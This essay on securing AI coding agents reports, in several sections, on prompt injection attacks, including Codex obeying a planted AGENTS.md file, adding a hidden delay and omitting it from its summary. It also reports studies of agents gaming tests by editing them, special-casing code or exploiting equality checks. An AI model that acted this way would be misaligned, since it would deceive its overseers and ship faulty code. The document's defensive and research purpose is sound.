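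Coding agents have exposed tokens through ordinary software flaws as well as prompt injection. *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, by the security company BeyondTrust, describes such a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In command injection, a program passes outside text to the command line in a way that lets part of the text run as a command. BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI issued a first fix a week later and two more in January 2026. These fixes addressed the command injection, but keeping tokens out of the agent's environment would also protect them from similar undiscovered flaws.

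Agents that run in CI need the same limits, because a stranger may be able to start one by opening a pull request. OWASP calls the danger a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its permissions. OWASP's general guidance is to give each CI agent only the credentials its job requires, and to require approval before it pushes commits or changes a workflow. For example, an agent that only comments on the payment fix needs permission to read the code and post a comment, but not the key for deploying the service.

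### Protecting the files that steer later steps

Many coding agents begin by reading an instruction file in the repository, often called AGENTS.md, which explains the project's conventions. Repositories may also contain CI configuration and hooks, which are commands that a tool runs automatically when certain events occur. An executor that can edit these files, or the tests used to check its work, can influence steps it has no permission to carry out itself.

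NVIDIA recommends that only the user edit an agent's configuration files, by hand, and that the agent be unable to modify them even with the user's approval. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, and a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies it. In case B, protecting these files keeps the executor from copying the planted instruction into a file that the reviewer, or a later executor, will trust. The file that lists the project's packages can't be locked this way because some legitimate fixes need a new package, so changes to it need separate approval.

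NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) shows what can happen without this protection. NVIDIA's security team built a program that prints "Hello, World!" and depends on a malicious outside library. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting. During the build, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file containing the attacker's instructions, and Codex followed them. It added a five-minute delay to the program and a comment asking AI summarizers not to mention the delay. The pull-request summary left it out. The attack worked even though Codex's internet access was off.

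Two boundaries failed here. Code from a dependency could write a file that the agent trusted as instructions, and the model summarizing the change treated a comment in the code as an instruction. A team can fix the first failure by making instruction files read-only inside the sandbox and preventing programs there from creating new ones. Checking pull requests for modified instruction files wouldn't have caught this attack, because the repository never tracked the library's file. Because of the second failure, nobody should rely on the summary to find out what changed. Both the delay and the unchanged greeting were visible in the code itself. Codex had left the greeting unchanged because the planted instructions told it to ignore the developer's request.

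NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the malicious library could already run code. OpenAI's conclusion fits case B well, where the package goes into the payment service anyway and an attacker gains little by also having it rewrite the source.

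The attack adds more to what a malicious library can already do when developers use that library only for building or testing. Such a library never becomes part of the product, but it can steer the agent into putting code there, and that code stays after the team discovers and removes the library. Backslash Security, a vendor that has examined a similar weakness in Codex, advises teams to audit instruction files as they would a build script, and never to let an unsupervised agent work on a repository they didn't write.

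### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Even with all these limits, one model still reads the bug report and decides what to do next. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing that work between two models. The privileged model can use tools and receives the user's request, but it never receives text from untrusted sources. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes data between them.

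If the user requests a summary of an email, the privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it under a name such as VAR1, and have VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it to the user when the privileged model sends the instruction to do so. The privileged model receives only the names. Willison allows it to receive the quarantined model's answer when that answer must come from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check it first. Text in a bug report could then cause the report to be filed under "refunds" instead of "double charges", but it couldn't pass a new instruction to the privileged model.

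Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. The protection also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text into a request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later identified another weakness, which is that untrusted text can change the data the plan uses even though it can't change the plan itself. Suppose the privileged model's plan is to install whichever package the bug report recommends. The quarantined model reads the report and returns the name of the attacker's package, and the controller installs it.

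### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, a system that its researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, using only the user's request. For a request to install the package recommended in issue 412, the plan might look like this:

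```
report = read_issue(412)
package = ask_quarantined_model("Which package is recommended?", report)
install(package)
```

The program fixes the control flow, meaning which actions can happen and in what order. Hidden text in the report can change the value of `package`, but it can't add a fourth line that uploads the payment code.

A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value. The labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, record where the value came from and who may read it. Values also inherit labels from the data used to produce them, so `package` is untrusted because `report` is untrusted.

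Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against a set of policies. A policy for `install` might allow any package on the company's approved list and require the user's approval for any other package whose name came from an untrusted source. In case B, this policy would stop the installation unless the user approved it. A different policy could stop the agent from sending the payment code to anyone not allowed to read it.

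Somebody has to write and update these policies, and Willison worries that users will approve requests out of fatigue. The labels also don't show whether data is correct. If the quarantined model reads the bug report and writes the fix itself, CaMeL can mark the fix as untrusted, but the team still needs another way to check whether it is safe.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report these figures from the original paper and add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output.

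AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require new plans along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such replanning, including 20 that involve managing GitHub repositories. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models in their main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks. Without a defence, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when not under attack, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded.

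Debugging is more like these open-ended tasks than like AgentDojo's. A developer often doesn't know which file to edit until a test fails, and the failure may point to a different file from the one the bug report mentions. CaMeL's program can contain alternatives, but the privileged model has to write them before anyone has looked at the code. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes loops and branches into the plan before the agent sees anything, which works to the extent that the planner can predict what will happen.

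A defence called DRIFT also starts with a plan, but it lets the agent depart somewhat from that plan and adds a validator that works during the run. Its results show the trade-off between completing tasks and stopping attacks. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of Li and colleagues' tasks when there was no attack, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, and better models reduce this loss but don't remove it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests used no policies on data, so the loss came from planning in advance. Writing policies adds further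 work, and *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its tests on Li and colleagues' benchmark because each group of tasks would need extensive policies.

CaMeL also needs tougher security tests. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have evaluated this kind of defence mostly against fixed sets of attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods later defeated twelve earlier defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the success rates first reported for most were near zero. CaMeL may hold up better because its checks follow fixed rules and don't rely on a model to recognise attacks. Narisetty and colleagues found some support for this in tests of Progent, which checks each tool call against permission rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But they used only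 one small model and one handwritten attack.

### When protected agents pass on untrusted text

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many coding systems have an orchestrator that gives tasks to several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the protection can fail even when every agent in such a system uses CaMeL.

An orchestrator was asked to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent could read the database and a second could send messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent and the orchestrator treated this text as untrusted data and didn't change their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the second agent, which treated everything in that message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

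The same thing can happen in case B if the orchestrator writes "Fix this bug" and adds a summary of the report. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can freely put tool results into their requests to one another, a single source of untrusted data is enough to break the guarantee for the whole system.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate communication channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on tool output. The other carries data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an existing plan runs, but it can't add a new action.

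On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents exploited a message between agents. Success rates varied widely between models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have worked. Adding the second channel lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by only another 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

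### Fixed permissions instead of a fixed plan

For coding, it may be more practical to let agents change their plans but not their permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a system called CapScope that does this. Before any agent opens a file, a model uses only the developer's request and the project's file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed maximum set of permissions. Each agent then receives part of that set, and CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent making it.

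If a developer asks an agent to fix issue 412, the request is trusted but the text of the issue is not. The agent's maximum permissions are set before it reads the hidden instruction in case B. If they don't include installing packages, the instruction can't add that permission.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python bugs. An orchestrator coordinated one agent that ran the tests, one that edited the code and one that checked the result. The attacks were instructions for an agent to run a program in the project or write to a file, neither of which the repair required. The researchers placed these instructions in five locations, including code comments and test output. They compared four ways of setting permissions, with 75 runs for each.

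| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the attacks used ordinary actions that no such list would include. A shared policy has to allow everything that any agent needs, so if one agent must edit the payment code, the agent that reads a malicious message in the test output can edit it too. Under CapScope, the agents still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but they usually lacked permission for it.

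CapScope fixed as many bugs as the shared policy but took much longer, partly because blocked agents often tried the same action again. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the agent running the tests proposed the right fix, but the system never passed it to the agent that could make the edit. The remaining three runs fixed the bug but exceeded the time limit.

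*Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the separation in a different way. The agent that edits the code receives untrusted text only as limited hints. Its instructions remind it that hints are not commands, and a detector checks for suspicious ones. The hints give the agent information that CaMeL's planning model would never see, but the reminder and the detector both rely on a model to recognise an attack. The paper tests this design on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks.

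All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through AGENTS.md, which the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute them to permissions too broad for the subtask, or to planted text that influenced which permissions an agent received. Their test was small and used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. CapScope also needs a sandbox, because a permitted test command will run whatever code the project contains. It doesn't check what the agent writes in files the agent is allowed to edit.

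## The reviewer: judging a change it cannot edit

Limited permissions would not have prevented the error in case A of the payment example, where the agent edited the right file but misunderstood what a retry was. The reviewer has to catch errors like that by reading the proposed change and judging whether to accept it.

GitHub's Copilot, for example, both writes and reviews code. Copilot cloud agent writes code and opens pull requests. Copilot code review comments on pull requests and, since September 2026, can approve them.

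### What the reviewer should read

The reviewer needs the requirement in its original form, which for the payment fix is the bug report. Without it, the reviewer can judge only whether the code does what its author apparently intended, as the fix in case A does. The reviewer also needs the full diff, which lists every line the change adds or removes, so that it can see edits to files not mentioned in the bug report.

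Code outside the diff can also reveal a problem or show that a suspicion is unfounded. Keeping the list of charged keys in the login session is a mistake because every login starts with an empty list, but a reviewer has to read the code that creates sessions to see this. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a case in which a Copilot reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file already handled missing products, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

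The review should also include test results and the exact version of the code that produced them. The results should come from CI, because an executor could paste in a result from an earlier version or make one up.

According to GitHub, Copilot code review analyses the diff, the pull request's metadata and the rest of the repository. It can also look up the issue behind a change, and is more likely to do so when the pull request's description gives the issue's number. The executor usually writes that description, so it can influence which requirement the reviewer sees. It would be safer for the program that started the task to supply the number.

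Case B exposes a larger gap. GitHub excludes dependency files such as package.json and Gemfile.lock from Copilot's reviews. JavaScript and Ruby projects list their outside packages in these files, so Copilot's reviewer would not check the line that adds the attacker's package to such a project. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that Copilot's coding agent compares new dependencies with GitHub's database of security advisories. But a package published yesterday probably isn't in the database.

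The reviewer shouldn't rely on the executor's summary or reasoning. In case A, that would mean adopting the executor's misreading of the bug report. A compromised executor can also leave things out of its summary, as Codex did with the planted delay. The reasoning can still be useful, for example if it shows that the agent deleted a failing test. A workable rule is that the reviewer may use the executor's words as evidence against a change but never for it. The reviewer would form its view from the requirement and the code, then check whether the executor's description matches.

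Copilot's design partly achieves this. According to GitHub, Copilot can't see replies to its review comments, so replies can't persuade it to drop an objection, though the author can still edit the description.

### What it may return, and why it can't edit

A review should contain a verdict, the location of each problem and the reason it is a problem. The merge gate needs only the verdict, and should accept it only in a fixed form such as "approve" or "reject", so that the rest of the review's wording cannot affect the gate. Whoever fixes the code needs the locations and reasons. If that is the executor, it should treat them as untrusted text, like any other agent's output.

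If a reviewer can both edit a branch and approve it, an attacker who steers the reviewer can write a bad change and approve it without having to steer the executor too. Even without an attacker, a reviewer that repairs a fault is then judging its own work.

Convenience pushes products in the other direction. Copilot's review comments have a "Fix with Copilot" button that hands the problem to the cloud agent, which can commit its fix to the same pull request. The reviewer itself doesn't edit anything, but the same product has now found the fault and fixed it, and a user may ask it to approve the result.

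The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes a system that separates the jobs more clearly. Claude Ship's PR Steward fixes failing checks and responds to feedback, but doesn't approve or merge changes. Another component, Claude Approvals, approves them under a policy the team writes. How much protection this separation provides depends on whether the components also have separate credentials.

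A reviewer that can run code needs its own sandbox. Copilot's reviewer works in a disposable environment, and since July 2026 a firewall has restricted its network access by default. Teams can add setup steps that install a project's dependencies. In case B, such a step might run the attacker's installation script on the reviewer's machine before the review begins. The firewall would limit what the script could send out, but it doesn't yet work on self-hosted runners, which are machines that a company supplies itself for these jobs.

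### Who can edit the reviewer's instructions

An author who can rewrite the reviewer's instructions can decide how strictly the reviewer judges the change. Those instructions therefore have to come from somewhere the author can't edit.

Copilot's reviews have taken account of the AGENTS.md file at the root of a repository since June 2026. A pull request can involve two versions of that file. One is on the base branch, which will receive the change and is usually protected. The other is on the head branch, which contains the proposed change and which the author can edit. Copilot used to read its custom instructions from the base branch, but on 17 July 2026 GitHub (2026) switched it to the head branch and named AGENTS.md among the files affected. GitHub's documentation still described the new behaviour in late October.

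GitHub made the switch so that developers could test new review instructions without merging them first. This is convenient when the author is trustworthy, but an executor that can push to its own branch can also change the reviewer's instructions. In case B, the planted text could cause the executor to list the attacker's package in AGENTS.md as an approved dependency. An executor could also mislead the reviewer by accident if it recorded its misreading of "retry" as a project convention. Copilot also takes instructions from REVIEW.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md if a repository has them, so protecting AGENTS.md alone isn't enough.

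An organization's owner can put review instructions in GitHub's settings, where a pull request can't alter them, but Copilot also reads the instruction files on the head branch. A team can better protect those files by making them read-only in the executor's sandbox and requiring a person to approve any pull request that changes one. The approval policy for Claude Approvals needs similar protection because it is a plain-language file in the repository.

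### How much AI reviewers catch

In October 2026, GitHub released ReviewBench, a benchmark that tests AI reviewers on 219 real pull requests from 187 public repositories. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub compiled its list of known faults by gathering candidates from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merging the duplicates, and assessing each one against the same criteria. GitHub also included fewer tiny, single-file changes than a random sample would have.

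The benchmark measures recall, the share of known faults that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are real faults. Users can combine the two into one score,

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*),

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. A larger β puts more weight on finding faults and less on avoiding false alarms. Suppose one reviewer has 75% precision and 61% recall, and a noisier one has 50% precision and 80% recall. With β = 1, the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.62. With β = 2, the order reverses, and they score 0.63 and 0.71. Which reviewer is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a fault than to investigate a false alarm.

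The list of known faults omits any that nobody has found, so a reviewer's true recall is probably lower than its measured recall. When a reviewer reports a fault that isn't on the list, an AI judge decides whether it is real. This gives credit for new discoveries, but the judge may make the same errors as the reviewer. GitHub compares systems mainly by recall on the known faults, which doesn't depend on the judge's decisions about other findings.

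With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in the benchmark, while the best setup using one model caught 61.3%. If two reviewers each missed 39% of the bugs independently, together they would miss only 15%. This pair missed about a third, which suggests that the two models miss many of the same bugs. The comparison is rough because splitting a fixed budget leaves less for each model, and the best single-model setup may have combined several runs.

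GitHub has also tested the three versions of its reviewer on real pull requests. It tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million of them, and Max in 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers used | 4 | 3 | 8, across three models |
| How it filters their findings | voting | an additional AI reviewer | an additional AI reviewer |
| Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | 57% | 61% | 67% |
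| Median time | about 4 minutes | about 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches 10 percentage points more of the issues, although the difference is uncertain because GitHub tested them on different sets of pull requests. Lite publishes a comment only if enough of its reviewers report the same issue. This removes some false alarms but can also discard a bug that only one reviewer noticed.

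Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. It leaves just over one comment per review, so a team can expect an unfounded comment about once every three or four reviews. That is tolerable when a developer can dismiss the comment, but if every comment blocked a merge, the unfounded ones would hold up a lot of good changes.

All of these figures come from GitHub, which sells the reviewer, and they measure comments. A merge gate acts on approvals, which can have quite different error rates. If a change has three faults, a reviewer that finds one has a recall of only 33%, but it may still withhold approval and so block all three. Another reviewer might find two, consider them minor, and approve the change, missing a serious third fault.

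Before letting an AI approval count, a team needs to know how often the reviewer approves seriously faulty changes and how often it rejects sound ones. The team can estimate both by running the reviewer on old pull requests whose faults are now known. Anthropic recommends starting Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode, which would let a team compare its decisions with those of human reviewers before giving it any authority.

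### Whether models go easy on their own work

A model might judge its own code leniently because it has the same blind spots it had when writing, because it is still in the conversation where it wrote the code, or because it knows who the author is. A different model addresses the blind spots, a fresh session removes the conversation, and leaving out the author's name hides who wrote the code.

Early research on whether models favour their own output mostly concerned prose. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 and an early Claude model favoured their own answers, but thought their data too limited to confirm it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models preferred their own news summaries even without being told which ones they had written.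 Training a model to recognise its own writing better also strengthened this preference. Leaving out the author's name therefore wouldn't have been enough to prevent this bias in those models. Those models are now long out of date, and their preference for their own prose may not carry over to code, where tests can often show which answer is correct.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, including programming. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more prone to favour its wrong answer. A reviewer's job is to catch those errors, so this bias matters even if the model's preference for its own answers is mostly justified.

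*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the conversation from the effect of authorship. Models judging coding and tool-use actions missed more bad ones when the judgment came later in the conversation that had produced the action than when the same action appeared in a fresh conversation. Simply telling a model that it had produced the action didn't make it lenient.

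The best-supported remedy is therefore to start the reviewer in a fresh session, without the executor's conversation, whichever model it uses. This takes little effort. Switching to a different model as well may add little, judging by GitHub's two-model result. A second run of the same model can also help, since GitHub found that separate runs spot different bugs.

### When Copilot's approval counts

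On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot's approval count, as a colleague's would, toward the approvals a repository requires before merging. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* distinguishes this approval from the assessment that Copilot now includes in every review. The assessment shows whether Copilot considers the change ready, but doesn't count toward the required approvals.

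The feature is off by default, and GitHub still calls it a preview. An administrator can block it for a whole enterprise or leave the choice to each organization, which can leave it to each repository. Repository administrators can also choose the file paths that Copilot may approve.

An approval lapses when someone pushes new commits. Otherwise an executor could get approval for a harmless fix and then add the attacker's package before the merge. Copilot automatically reviews the new version only if the team has turned on reviews for every push, so someone may have to request another review.

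These controls are only as strong as the protection of the accounts that can change them. Since November 2026, programs have also been able to manage Copilot's review settings through GitHub's API (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). This makes it easier to apply one policy to many repositories, but an agent with an administrator's token might use the same API to loosen that policy.

### Whether Copilot may approve its own agent's changes

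GitHub's published rules don't make clear whether Copilot can approve pull requests opened by its cloud agent, but they suggest that it can if an administrator has enabled approvals. In April 2026, before Copilot approvals existed, GitHub required a human to review and merge the agent's draft pull requests, and the agent could do neither. GitHub has since extended Copilot's full review to the agent's pull requests, and the rules for approvals don't exclude them.

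GitHub prevents an account from approving a pull request it opened, but the rule applies only to accounts. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user wanted one Cursor automation to approve minor changes made by another. GitHub blocked the approval because both automations used the same account. Cursor's reply suggested connecting the user's personal GitHub account, so that GitHub would attribute the pull request to the user while Cursor's bot approved it. The two accounts would then be different, although the same product had written and approved the change.

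Copilot's reviewer has its own bot account. The cloud agent seems to open pull requests under a different account, in which case the rule wouldn't stop the reviewer from approving them. A team that wants to forbid this can use a harmless pull request to test whether the reviewer's approval counts, and leave approvals off if it does.

This could remove the second person from a review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that when a developer asks Copilot for a change, that developer's own approval doesn't count and another reviewer must approve. Before September, the other reviewer had to be a colleague, unless the team had connected another bot that could approve changes. If Copilot's reviewer can give that approval, one developer can request a change and merge it without anyone else reading it.

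### Should AI approvals count?

The first argument for counting them is the volume of code to review. ArmorCode, a security company, surveyed 200 senior security and technology leaders, and 40% named the amount of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. Anthropic makes a similar argument for Claude Ship, saying that Claude writes most of its Claude Code team's code and that approval had therefore become the bottleneck.

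Anthropic also reports that the number of pull requests this team merged more than doubled between June and September, and that the proportion it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. Nobody has independently checked these figures. The drop is encouraging, but the rate reflects only faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Better models or easier tasks could also have lowered it.

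Without AI approval, a change may still not get a careful human review. At the fintech startup described earlier, most of one account's approvals came from a script that only confirmed the tests had passed. The Cursor user was still clicking "approve" by hand on minor documentation changes. An AI reviewer that reads every line of such changes could easily do better than a hurried person, even if it misses a third of serious bugs.

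Part of the case against a separate reviewer is that it can make the same errors as the executor. In case A, a reviewer that misreads "retry" as the executor did will approve the fix, and the joint-miss formula shows how much protection this removes. Copilot's reviewer and other coding agents can also read project rules from the same AGENTS.md, so one wrong sentence in that file can mislead both the reviewer and the executor.

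People can also ask an AI reviewer to judge the same change repeatedly, which a busy colleague might not tolerate. GitHub warns that Copilot may not follow every instruction the same way each time. If a reviewer rejects a faulty change 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. The gate can prevent this by treating a rejection as final until the code changes or a person overrules it. Copilot doesn't provide such a veto by default, because its reviews are only comments.

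Repeated attempts can happen without any bad intent. GitHub says its cloud agent, by default, has Copilot code review check its changes and tries to fix any problems before it finishes a pull request. This is a good way to improve code, but it makes a later approval from the same reviewer less informative. Suppose the reviewer can recognise the fault in 60 of 100 faulty changes, and the agent fixes those 60. If the same reviewer then decides whether to approve the other 40, it would catch some because its results vary between runs, but probably not many. It would approve the rest, each with a clean record.

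The volume argument is strongest for changes whose mistakes are easy to undo, such as corrections to documentation. Teams can use Copilot's path limits to start there. I would not count its approval for changes to payment code, CI configuration or the reviewer's own instruction files, and especially not for changes to dependency files, which it doesn't review. GitHub advises teams to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

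Attackers are a further reason for caution. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptive malicious contributors won approval in 15.7% of 159 cases against one AI reviewer and 20.8% against another. A verdict based on reading the code also needs evidence from running it. The choice of what to run matters as much as the ability to run it, because a reviewer that tests only the behaviour it already suspects can overlook another flaw.

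Some problems barely show in the code. Help Net Security cites a study by New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software, in which AI-generated code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in running systems as peer-reviewed code written by engineers. Some of these problems appeared only under real traffic or when the code interacted with other services. The comparison does not separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of peer review.

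Running the code can also show which of a reader's suspicions are correct, though it can take time. In a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 possible vulnerabilities. Researchers then spent about 80 hours testing and reviewing them, and confirmed 99. The decisive test for the payment fix is much quicker. It sends a charge, logs the customer out and in again, and sends the same charge a second time. If the customer pays twice, the fix is wrong, regardless of how many reviewers approved it.

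## The verifier: producing evidence the executor cannot shape

Any executor could write the fresh-login test that exposes case A, but one that has misread "retry" has no reason to. The verifier's job is to produce evidence that doesn't depend on the executor's assumptions or goals.

### Three ways an executor's own tests can mislead

Sion and April describe three ways in which an agent's passing tests can make its code look better than it is.

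The executor may optimise for the tests. Suppose a test sends the purchase key "abc123" twice and expects one charge. Code that ignores a repeated request only when the key is "abc123" will pass. If the executor's loop ends as soon as the tests pass, nothing in the loop favours a real fix over this code.

The executor's code and tests may also share a misreading, as in case A, and then a hundred more tests based on that misreading would pass too.

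The executor may also test only the cases it thought of. For example, it might correctly store the charged keys for each customer but test only an immediate retry. If a colleague later moves the keys into the login session, every test will still pass, even though a retry after a new login could charge the customer twice.

Comparing visible tests with hidden ones gives a measure of the problem. Both sets come from the same specification, but the executor sees only the visible set. Sion and April define the evaluation gap over a set of tasks as

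Δ = P(program passes all visible tests) − P(program passes all hidden tests).

If 95 of 100 programs pass every visible test and 70 pass every hidden test, the gap is 25 percentage points.

The number is only as reliable as the hidden tests. If their author also reads "retry" narrowly, case A produces no gap. Hidden tests can also check for behavior that the specification doesn't require. In a pilot on 20 small tasks, Sion and April found one program that failed hidden tests because the tests used a negative input that the specification didn't cover.

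### Agents that pass tests they should fail

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents game tests by giving them tasks that no program can pass without violating the specification. It adapted tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, which has real bugs from large repositories. One version of each task changed a single expected value in the tests, for example from 2 to 3. The other kept the original test and added a second one that contradicts it. The agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so the share of these tasks that an agent passes is its cheating rate.

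GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests. Others added special cases to their code, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return a different output for the same input on the second call. A few returned objects programmed to compare as equal to anything.

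Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar but simpler experiment on models newer than GPT-5 in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts. An attempt counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file or if its final code passed the contradictory test.

| Model | Cheated, of 120 attempts | Explained the conflict clearly when it cheated |
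|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 of 120 |

The two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other models mostly noticed the contradiction too. Two AI judges agreed that the agent recognised it in its reasoning in 454 of the 467 attempts where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its code until the incorrect test passed and never edited the test file, so making the tests read-only would not have stopped it.

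The instructions explain part of this. They told agents to follow the specification, but also said the task would be accepted once all tests passed. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying the specification takes priority and the agent should leave the bad test failing and report it. No agent cheated in 280 further attempts. Every team should include such a sentence, since it takes almost no effort to add.

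Stricter prompts reduced cheating less in large repositories, at least with older models. The strictest of four prompts cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but on SWE-bench a stricter prompt cut the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for a human lowered the SWE-bench rate further, to 9%, although this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

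Agents also find shortcuts in ordinary tasks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited successful attempts on several benchmarks. They confirmed cheating only if the record showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the score. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repository tasks, they compared models on the tasks that all the models had passed. Confirmed cheating rose from 24% of these tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

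The models ran under different conditions, including different access to the network and to old versions of the code, so the results apply to those runs and don't establish a fixed trait of each model. They still show the risk of designing a pipeline around the good behaviour of one release, since the next model may behave quite differently and the team may not notice the change from its test reports.

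### How much visible tests overstate

The largest gaps have appeared on large programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 systems from scratch, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests try each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets.

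SpecBench's gap is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. This is more lenient than Sion and April's version. A program that passes every visible test and 99% of the hidden ones has a gap of one percentage point in SpecBench, but their formula counts its hidden-test result as a complete failure.

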